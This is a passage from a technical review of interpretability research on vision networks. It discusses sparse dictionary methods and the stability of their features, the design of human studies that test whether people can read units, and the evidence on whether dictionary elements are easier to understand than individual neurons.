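| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0, 0, 1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three vectors exactly. For the third image, the first gives 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.7), and the second gives 1 × (0.7, 0.7). The NMF objective is therefore zero for both and does not favor either one. With k = 3, it also leaves the third element undetermined, since that element could be, say, (0.2, 0.9) with a coefficient of zero for every image.

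Adding a preference for sparsity changes this. The entries of the codes sum to 3.4 with two elements and to 3 with three, so the larger dictionary has the lower L1 penalty. Three elements are necessary if only one may be active per image, because the three vectors point in different directions, but either dictionary works if two may be active.

But the sparser dictionary isn't necessarily the right one, because its three elements simply copy the three images. A dictionary with one element per image can reconstruct any dataset perfectly, with only one element active for each image, but it explains nothing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which a random dictionary with 1,000 elements has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two.

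We cannot tell from the activations alone whether the third image contains a third feature or a mixture of the first two. We would need more images, or evidence about how later layers use the two neurons.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one element of a smaller dictionary with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the example of three SAEs trained on a language model. The SAE with 1 million elements had one feature for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. The paper also examines five coffee features from a single SAE, whose descriptions suggested five different areas of meaning. Words from any of these areas activated all five features, so the researchers could not use the words to tell the features apart.

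Splitting can hide what the network is doing. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that if a punctuation feature splits into separate features for question marks, periods and commas, the dictionary no longer has an element for punctuation, even though the network may use that concept. People may still find the narrower elements easier to recognise. Nine photographs of golden retrievers look more alike than nine photographs of dogs of various breeds, so a larger dictionary could score higher on a test of visual coherence without explaining the network any better.

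In a related problem, feature absorption, a general element fails to activate on inputs that a more specific one already covers. Suppose a language model represents both "starts with L" and "lion". An accurate code for the word "lion" would have two active elements. If the lion element also includes the direction for "starts with L", the general element can stay at zero. Training for sparsity therefore favors dictionaries whose general elements miss such inputs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its account, dictionary learning recovers features stably if turning one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. That condition fails here, because "lion" is always off when "starts with L" is off.

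Top examples cannot reveal such gaps, because they include only inputs that activated the element. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activated a feature, asked it to write similar texts, and checked whether these activated the feature too. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Human annotators then compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with ones that had succeeded. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for genuine examples, so the failures were not due to poor imitations. Features were also less sensitive on average in SAEs with more elements.

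If the number of features levels off as a dictionary grows, that is a useful sign that the dictionary is large enough, but whether it levels off depends on the sparsity setting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks trained on an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features. With an L1 strength of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off. At 0.01 it kept growing, and at 10 the features disappeared. In a real network, nobody knows the correct number. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that smaller SAEs miss some information and that elements of larger ones often break down into combinations of simpler elements. They suggest either looking for other methods or choosing the size that suits the task.

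### Does a second run find the same elements?

Even with fixed settings, the result of training an SAE depends on its random starting weights, because the loss has many local minima (solutions that no small change improves) and different starting weights lead to different ones. To compare two runs, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between elements from each run, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They count two elements as a match if the similarity exceeds some threshold.

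Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) found surprisingly few matches between the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data from language models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same data and found more matches. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) varied the number of active elements, K. For vision models, the best evidence on such matches is a check in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

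| Study | Network | Criterion for a match | Elements matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | at least 0.7 for encoder and decoder, in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | the same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other runs | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% (K = 64), 56% (K = 128), 3% (K = 256) |
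| Colin and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*) | six vision transformers | above 0.5 in one other run | 50% to 84% |

The criteria differ too much to rank the networks. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees, so the criterion for the vision models was lenient. It was still far stricter than chance, since the best match for a given element among 7,680 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. The shares for the individual models were 50% for CLIP, 51% for DINOv3, 65% and 80% for two models trained with labels, 77% for SigLIP and 84% for DINOv2.

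In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues report an average similarity of only about 0.5 for DINOv2 under the best one-to-one pairing of elements. They found older dictionary methods more stable, which supports Colin and colleagues' second reason for choosing NMF. They also made SAEs about as stable by requiring each element to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

Within a single network, stability depends heavily on the SAE's settings. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with K = 256, most elements were rarely or never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. Longer training improved stability at the two smaller values of K. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less, and that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

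An element's examples give some indication of whether it would appear in another training run. In the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, automatically written descriptions of unstable elements more often mentioned surface patterns such as parts of words. The language model GPT-5 classified elements as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. But an element with a clear pattern can still be unstable. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, an element responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored highly on an automated test. Its closest partner in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. People in a study might rate the first element as highly interpretable, even though a second dictionary for the same network would not contain it.

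Gerasimov and colleagues give a more reassuring account. The unstable elements in their SAEs did not match one by one across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Removing unstable elements also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

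Average human scores may therefore be more reproducible than individual elements. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how well people could point to where a feature was active in a new image. Counting only the elements that had a match in the second run changed each model's median score by at most 0.033, which suggests that unstable elements had little effect on the results. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with elements from the second dictionary.

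### How close an element lies to a neuron

Some dictionary elements are almost the same as a neuron, while others combine hundreds of them. Hoyer's index, which Colin and colleagues use to measure this axis-alignment, is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

In a layer with four neurons, √p = 2. For the element (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum of the weights, ‖d‖₁, and the length, ‖d‖₂, are both 1, so the index is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For (1, 1, 0, 0), the sum is 2 and the length is √2, so their ratio is about 1.41 and the index is (2 − 1.41)/(2 − 1) ≈ 0.59. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 4/2 = 2, so the index is 0.

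The same element can score differently in a larger layer. In a layer of 512 neurons, an element that weights two neurons equally has an index of 0.98, and one that weights about 140 neurons equally has an index of 0.5. An element with a middling score can therefore be far from the direction of every single neuron.

The average index of a dictionary also depends on its size. In the example with three images, both elements of the smaller dictionary lie on a neuron axis, so the average is 1. The larger dictionary adds (0.7, 0.7), which scores 0, so the average falls to 0.67 even though the activations are the same. If one network has a lower average than another, it may have more superposition, or the same k may suit the two networks differently.

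## Testing whether people can read a unit

Researchers usually test whether people understand a unit with a forced-choice task, in which a participant picks which of two new images strongly activates it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, developed the task for the inner layers of an image network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran it on nine networks, with far more participants, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Every trial has a right answer, so researchers can measure participants' performance without asking them how well they think they understand the unit.

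### One trial

Suppose the unit responds to lettering. The right side of the participant's screen shows nine photographs that activate the unit strongly, such as shop signs, newspapers and book covers. The left side shows nine that activate it as weakly as possible, perhaps a meadow, a sleeping dog and a bowl of fruit. These eighteen pictures are the reference images. Two query images appear between them, a bus with an advertisement on its side and an empty beach.

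The participant picks the bus by clicking one of three numbers next to it, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident". A green frame then appears around the bus to show that the answer was right. Nobody tells the participant what the unit detects or whether to look for colours, shapes or objects. In the 2023 study, each person first had to solve at least five practice trials. They then did 40 real trials mixed with five very easy ones, which showed whether they were paying attention, and they saw each unit no more than once.

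To prepare 20 trials for one unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the photographs in ImageNet's training set by how strongly they activated the unit. They used the top 180 as the strongly activating references and the next 20 as the correct answers. They divided the 180 into nine groups by rank and took one image from each group for every trial, so that the references were similarly strong across trials. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. The training set has about 1.28 million images, so the strongly activating references and correct answers all come from the top 0.02%.

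Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible in this way because they wanted to find out how much people could learn from such images at best.

### Photographs beat synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues designed their study to test whether synthetic images explain a unit better than ordinary photographs do. They used GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1) and treated each channel, averaged over all positions, as one unit. In their first experiment, ten people chose the right query in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

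One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the queries are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. Synthetic images are also supposed to isolate what causes a unit to activate, which should help with any kind of query.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the reference images that participants saw. They were right 73% of the time with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% of the time with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. For synthetic images, the same change raised the score only from about 65% to 72%. Adding more references and adding weakly activating ones each improved accuracy.

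This experiment also found no significant difference between lay participants and people who knew feature visualization or at least convolutional networks (p = 0.44). A group of 23 is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result gave later researchers some reason to recruit members of the public online. Channels that researchers had chosen as especially easy to interpret did not score significantly better than random ones.

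Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials channel by channel and were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". Three participants said that the weakly activating references were important to their decisions. A control experiment six years later suggests that these two observations are connected.

### Which part of the image matters

A participant can match a query to the references by recognising the general scene, without knowing which part of it the unit responds to. If all the strong references show dogs in gardens, a new photograph of a dog in a garden is an easy choice, whether the unit detects snouts, fur or grass. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) rules this out by making both queries from the same photograph.

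The test used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. The square was where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. For a snout detector, this would be the copy in which the snout is still visible.

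The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned each to one kind of reference image. Participants were right in about 67% of trials with synthetic references. They were right in 66% to 67% with photographs, a mix of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. People who saw no references were right in 60% of trials.

They could do this because some parts of a photograph are likely to matter to almost any unit. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would give 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied pixels, such as blue sky. Seeing what activates the unit improved accuracy by only about seven points over seeing nothing, and by about four points over these rules, which use no information about the unit.

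Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Part of the difficulty came from the images. A square of fixed size may cover only half of what the unit responds to, and participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Even so, the contrast with the 92% in the earlier experiment suggests that people can often match a photograph to a unit without being able to tell what in the photograph the unit responds to.

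### Nine networks and no benefit from scale

By 2023, vision models had become much larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues gave two reasons why the units in these models might also be easier to understand. Features don't have to share units as much in a network with more units, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

The researchers tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some comparisons isolated one change, such as that between a ResNet-50 trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs and one trained on 400 million captioned images. They included a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input because earlier work had suggested that such networks give clearer synthetic images.

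The study sampled 84 units from each network, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. Each unit received 30 responses per kind of reference image. In total, the study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on all nine networks. They did no better on any other network than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference of ten points as practically relevant. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both, including the robust ResNet-50, although synthetic images helped much more with that network than with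 the ordinary ResNet-50.

This study tested only individual neurons or channels, so its results are relevant to the neuron basis as well as to scale. If single neurons carried no readable meaning, participants would have scored 50%, which is chance. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that studying networks one neuron at a time is not entirely misguided, but that their scores do not rule out other codes. For example, people could still solve many trials for a neuron that responds to both lettering and wheels.

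### How much an 80% score tells us

Participants would score 50% on average by guessing, so an 80% score overstates how often they knew the answer. If they know the answer in a share u of trials and guess in the others, their expected score is u + (1 − u)/2. A score of 80% therefore means that they knew the answer in 60% of trials. The average also hides large differences between units, since some may be clear to everyone while others leave people guessing. With 30 responses, a unit's score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction, so the study cannot rank individual units precisely.

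The use of extreme images matters more. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on 400 million images, keeping the same strongly and weakly activating references but making both kinds of query less extreme. They took the strong queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell at each step. They call the drop at the 99th percentile "drastic", and with synthetic references accuracy there was close to chance. Units that had been easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

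An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of all photographs do, but in a set of 1.28 million, about 12,800 photographs still rank above it. The original queries were among the top 200. An 80% score therefore shows that people can usually tell a unit's most extreme images from those at the opposite extreme, but not that they can predict how the unit will respond to an ordinary photograph, or even to one that activates it fairly strongly.

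The fall may have happened because people formed the wrong idea of the unit from its top images, or because they formed the right idea but the less extreme images don't contain what the unit detects. For example, if a unit detects golden retrievers perfectly, only images well above the 99th percentile of its activation contain one. At the 99th percentile, a participant who has correctly worked out what the unit detects still has to choose between two photographs without a golden retriever.

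Zimmermann and colleagues argued that the harder version was fair because a unit's activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly. A separate hump for the top images could mean that the unit behaves differently there, but they found none in the 15 GoogLeNet units they plotted. This support is weaker than it seems, because what a unit responds to can change with activation strength even when the curve is smooth, as in the ResNet-50 neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals.

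Whichever explanation is right, the weaker responses matter because they account for most of a neuron's total effect in Oikarinen and Weng's measurements. Learned directions do not obviously solve the problem. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, an automated version of the task became harder with less extreme images for both neurons and directions.

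### Solving the trial by elimination

Participants can also find the right answer from the weakly activating references. Suppose the nine weakly activating images on the left all show corn, while the nine strongly activating images on the right have nothing obvious in common. One query shows corn and the other a bicycle. A participant can reject the corn and choose the bicycle without knowing what the unit responds to.

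In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues tested how often this works, using two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Their control trials kept everything from the original trials except the nine strong references. They replaced these with images that ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 for the unit, and therefore revealed little or nothing about what activates it. If the task measured only whether people understood what activates the unit, they should have scored 50% on these trials.

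Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). Borowski and colleagues could not have noticed this from their condition without references, because it removed both the weakly and the strongly activating images.

The size of the advantage differs between the networks, so their published scores, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, are not directly comparable. Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's control score, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Another reasonable correction assumes that participants solve a share u of the trials through understanding and get the rest right at the same rate as in the control, b. The score is then u + (1 − u)b, so u = (score − b)/(1 − b).

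| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with mid-ranked references, b | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Published score minus b | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of trials solved by understanding, u | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The two networks are practically equal on the second calculation, and the reversal is uncertain even on the first. The 95% confidence intervals for the control scores run from 58.1% to 62.0% and from 51.3% to 55.9%. The gap of 3.4 points between the subtracted scores therefore has a margin of error of about 3 points from the control scores alone, and uncertainty in the published scores adds to it. The intervals are also calculated as if every trial were independent, although each person contributed 40 trials. These results are good evidence that the networks have different baselines, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable of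 the two.

Participants who answer by elimination can still learn something true about a unit. Many of the units in the 2023 study can take negative values, and their "weakly activating" images are the ones that push them furthest below zero. A participant who notices that corn does this has learned what lowers the unit's value, but not what activates it, which is what the score is supposed to measure.

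Different baselines would also be a problem when comparing neurons with dictionary elements. If the dictionary is very sparse, most of an element's coefficients are exactly zero, so thousands of images may tie for last place. Nine images drawn from that tie may have nothing in common, which would leave a participant with nothing to eliminate. A neuron that can go far below zero could have nine bottom images with an obvious shared pattern. The neuron would then score higher for a reason unrelated to how well people understand what activates it. Colin and colleagues dealt with a related shortcut in their direct comparison of the two by matching the labels of the images.

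### Clicking on the right place

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong image. They measured how well people can say where an SAE element is active, which they call localizability, and what it represents, which they call semanticity.

In both tasks, participants first see an explanation of the unit, which consists of one synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the unit, and a heatmap showing where the unit is active in each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the localizability task, participants then see a new photograph, without a heatmap, and click where they think the unit is active.

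To score a click, the researchers look up the value of the new photograph's heatmap at that point. They compute p, the share of the heatmap's pixels with this value or a lower one, and p_μ, the share of pixels at or below the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ if p is less than p_μ, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise.

Suppose the heatmap has ten pixels, with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 20 and 50. Their mean is 10. Eight of the ten values are at or below the mean, so p_μ is 0.8.

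| Value where the person clicks | p | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1 |

Without this adjustment, a click on the value 9 would score 0.8 because 9 is higher than most values in the image, even though the unit is less active there than on average. Colin and colleagues say the score is anchored to chance, at 0.5, so that they can compare units whose activity covers a small area with units whose activity is spread out.

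"Chance" here means a click on a place of average activity, not a random click. In the example, random clicks on the ten pixels would average 0.40. For a heatmap with many pixels, the average for random clicks is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which equals 0.5 only if half of the pixels lie below the mean. When the activity is concentrated in a small area, most pixels lie below the mean and random clicks average less than 0.5, so a score of 0.5 is somewhat better than random. When the activity is evenly spread, a score of 0.5 is no better than random.

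People who don't understand a unit probably wouldn't click at random. They might click on the most conspicuous object, which did better than guessing in the occlusion experiment. Colin and colleagues say that participants must rely on genuine understanding because there is no distractor. One could test how far that is true by asking people to click without seeing any explanation of the unit.

The scores also depend on the heatmaps being right. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, every network's score fell, by 0.06 to 0.14, and the ranking of the networks stayed only roughly the same.

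### Describing a unit in words

In the semanticity task, participants write one short sentence about what the unit represents and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues evaluate these descriptions in two ways.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. The researchers cut a small square around the most active point in each of the nine photographs. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to calculate how similar the description was to each square, and averaged the nine similarities. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from a different unit averaged 0.19.

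Agreement measures whether people describe the same unit in similar ways. A model converts each description into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of descriptions of the same unit. If people disagree and are unsure, the unit is probably ambiguous. If they are confident but their descriptions do not fit the images, the explanation has misled them.

Neither measure checks a description against the network itself. If a unit responds to water but all its top images show sailing boats, "boats" may be a plausible description that many people agree on, even though it is wrong. Cropping the images to the most active area reduces this risk, since the crop may contain mostly water. CLIP also has its own biases, and one of the networks in the study was a CLIP model, but six other scoring models gave broadly similar results.

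### Results for six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues used both tasks to compare two networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs with four foundation models, which developers train on large datasets for many uses. Of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. ViT-S, one of the two ImageNet networks, is smaller than the other five networks.

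The researchers chose 559 photographs and, for each network, took the three SAE elements that contributed most to its classification of each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different elements per network. They tested many elements briefly rather than a few thoroughly because a pilot had shown that this gave steadier averages. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
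|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size trained with labels, on all three measures of interpretability. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With the HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 in localizability falls from 0.064 to 0.014, and DINOv3 and CLIP score above ViT-S.

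Across the six networks, participants' confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. In the 2023 forced-choice study, participants who saw photographs were right more often when they were more confident, for almost every network. With synthetic references, this relationship mostly disappeared. Confidence may therefore help to identify the better answers about one network when the references are photographs, but be a poor guide to which network people understand best.

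More accurate networks were not easier to interpret. The correlation with ImageNet classification accuracy was negative but not significant, and six networks are too few to show that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated. People did better on networks whose elements were active in small, confined areas of an image. Colin and colleagues call this property locality and measure it by applying Hoyer's index to the pixels of the heatmaps. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. It describes where in an image an element is active, not whether the network's code is local or distributed over neurons.

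The 2023 study had looked for a similar relationship and not found it. Neurons with sharper contrasts in their activation maps were not reliably easier for participants, and the correlations within individual networks lay between −0.24 and 0.14. Both results can be right, because the 2023 study compared neurons within a network and the other compared averages between networks. A task in which people point to a place may also be easier when there is one clear place to point to.

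### No contest between neurons and dictionary elements yet

The six-network comparison used only SAE elements, so its results cannot show whether these are easier to understand than neurons. Colin and colleagues left neurons out, reasoning that they are often polysemantic. That may be a good reason for ranking networks, but it assumes part of what a comparison between neurons and dictionaries would have to test.

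Other work from 2026 has the same limitation. Colin, Oliver and Serre again asked people to predict where SAE elements would be active in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026). In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described 100 SAE elements from sets of four generated images and rated how clear the shared meaning was. This study aimed to compare methods of generating the images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues ran a user study to validate an automated interpretability score for SAE elements, not to compare them with neurons.

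As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people click on or describe both neurons and dictionary elements from the same layer. There is no technical obstacle to running one, because RISE requires only a number for each partly hidden image, and that number can be either a neuron's activation or an element's coefficient.

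## The direct comparison in image models

One study has already used the forced-choice task to compare neurons and dictionary elements from the same layers. In the version published in 2026, Colin and colleagues report three online experiments on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), an earlier version, has the same two experiments on ResNet50 but a different third one, and reaches a different result about how much the network relies on each kind of unit.

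### Pairing each neuron with an element

For ResNet50, Colin and colleagues began with 80 units that Zimmermann and colleagues had sampled for their 2023 study. Some of these were in convolutional layers, where activations can be negative. NMF cannot handle negative numbers, so Colin and colleagues replaced those units with the corresponding ones in the normalisation layers that follow. The 80 neurons came from 43 layers, and few layers contributed more than two. They took another 80 neurons from VGG16.

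The researchers then paired each neuron with an NMF element. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten elements from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the element that had the largest coefficient on the most images and illustrated it with the images that scored highest on it.

Suppose a neuron responds to lettering and wheels. A lettering element dominates 170 of its 300 top images, a wheels element dominates 90, and other elements dominate the remaining 40, so the lettering element becomes the neuron's partner. People tested on the neuron see shop signs mixed with tractors, while people tested on the element see only signs.

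The researchers chose this procedure to find out whether a neuron's top images mix several patterns, and whether people find one of those patterns easier to see by itself. Pairing also gives a one-to-one comparison, whereas elements drawn at random from one large dictionary might have differed from the neurons in subject matter as well as in basis. Taking the dominant element means testing the pattern that accounts for the largest share of the neuron's top images, not a rare one that happens to be easy to see.

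Each participant saw only neurons or only dictionary elements, so nobody could compare the two or guess what the researchers hoped to find. Participants practised on nine trials with simple patterns such as checkerboards, rough fur or the colour green, and had to get at least five right. They then did 40 real trials and five attention checks, in which the correct query also appeared among the reference images. The analysis excluded anyone who failed more than one check. The researchers prepared ten versions of each trial with different pictures, so that a unit's score would not depend on one particular set.

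### Matching the subjects of the photographs

Experiment I used the ordinary task, which people can sometimes solve by elimination. In one trial, the weakly activating references and one of the queries showed monkeys, so participants could rule out that query without recognizing what the strongly activating references had in common.

Experiment II was designed to prevent this shortcut by showing the same kinds of things on both sides of the screen. For each trial, the researchers looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating images. They then looked for ten images with the same mix of labels among the 400 that activated the unit least. If they could not find ten, they used broader labels from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. "Golden retriever" becomes "retriever", then "sporting dog", then "hunting dog". They dropped the case if three such steps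 were not enough, but only one unit was excluded entirely.

The match is often loose. ImageNet's validation set has 50 golden retrievers. To find ten of them among the 400 images that activate a golden-retriever detector least, a fifth of all the golden retrievers would have to be in the bottom 0.8% of the ranking, when a detector should put them near the top. Apparently no trial reached an exact match, since the only categories in the 2024 analysis are "no control" and the three broader levels. The control is also weakest for class-specific units, where it matters most. The more a unit's top images belong to a single class, the further up WordNet the researchers had to go, and the easier it is to tell the two sides apart by subject. If dictionary elements are more class-specific than neurons, the trials for dictionary elements had the weaker control. Colin and colleagues looked through the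 trials by hand and judged the control only partly successful.

### More right answers with dictionary elements

| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| II: ResNet50, labels matched | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| III: VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

Participants answered more trials correctly with dictionary elements than with neurons in each experiment. Over 40 trials, a typical participant got about two more right in Experiment I and between three and four more in Experiment II.

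Experiment I tested almost the same units as Zimmermann and colleagues, so the neuron scores can be compared. Colin and colleagues found 78.8%, against about 83% in the earlier work, and regard this as a successful reproduction. The choice of images may explain the four-point difference. Colin and colleagues drew strongly activating references from the top 150 of 50,000 photographs, or 0.3%, while the 2023 study used the top 0.02% of a much larger set, and the task gets harder as the images become less extreme. The difference between the bases is only four or five points, about as large as this difference between two versions of the same test.

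The 2024 version tests more carefully whether the advantage is larger than chance would produce. It uses a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the basis while allowing for some people being better at the task and some units being harder than others. The results are z = 2.04 and p = 0.04 for Experiment I, and z = 3.93 and p < 0.001 for Experiment II. The p-values reported in the 2026 version are consistent with one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. For example, one result has z = 2.14 and p = 0.016, where a two-sided test would give 0.032. One-sided tests are defensible because the researchers did predict the direction, but the p-values from the two versions are not directly comparable.

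Allowing for differences between units, as the mixed model does, roughly halves the z values. In Experiment I, the reported 95% intervals around the scores are ±1.4 and ±1.5 points, which is what one gets by treating every answer as independent. Those intervals imply z = 4.5 for the difference, more than twice the mixed model's value. In Experiment II, the intervals imply a z of about 8.2, again roughly twice the mixed model's value. With 80 neurons, a few unusually clear or unclear ones can move the average, and testing more people on the same 80 does not reduce that uncertainty.

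The advantage over neurons in Experiment I also depends partly on the rule for choosing the element. The researchers tested two rules. Under the alternative, they kept the element that was most often dominant across 2,900 images instead of 300. Participants then scored 81%, and the difference from neurons was no longer significant (z = −1.39, p = 0.164). Changing the selection rule alone removed about half of the advantage. The researchers say that further quantitative and qualitative analysis led them to prefer the first rule.

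Choosing between two rules after seeing the results for both makes a p-value of 0.04 hard to take at face value. This matters much less for Experiment II, where the evidence is far stronger. But all the scores in the table come from one way of picking an element, and Experiment I directly indicates that another reasonable way would have produced a smaller gap.

### Did the label matching widen the gap?

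The gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points once the labels were matched. One explanation is that participants in Experiment I had solved some neuron trials by subject alone, and that matching removed this cue. Consistent with this, only the neuron score fell, and most of the change came from the deepest of ResNet50's four blocks of layers, where the gap grew from 8.2 to 17.1 points. Sorting by subject should help most there, because units near the output respond to particular classes of object.

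The statistics do not confirm this explanation, though it is plausible. When the researchers pooled both experiments and tested whether the effect of the basis differed between them, the result was not significant (p = 0.13). A second analysis, which used the level of WordNet matching instead of the experiment, also supported the simpler model, in which the control makes no difference to the gap. The matching was too uneven for the experiments to show that the control had no effect, but they also don't justify treating 8.9 points as the true advantage and 4.7 as an underestimate.

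### Does the advantage grow with depth?

Colin and colleagues (2026) conclude that dictionaries help more in deeper layers. They base this on finding that dictionary elements deeper in the network score significantly higher, while neurons show no significant correlation between depth and score. The correlations are 0.35 for elements and 0.09 for neurons in one pair, and 0.38 and 0.24 in the other.

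That inference is a common mistake. One correlation can be significant and another not when the two hardly differ, because they can fall just on either side of the significance threshold. Showing that two correlations differ requires a test of the difference between them.

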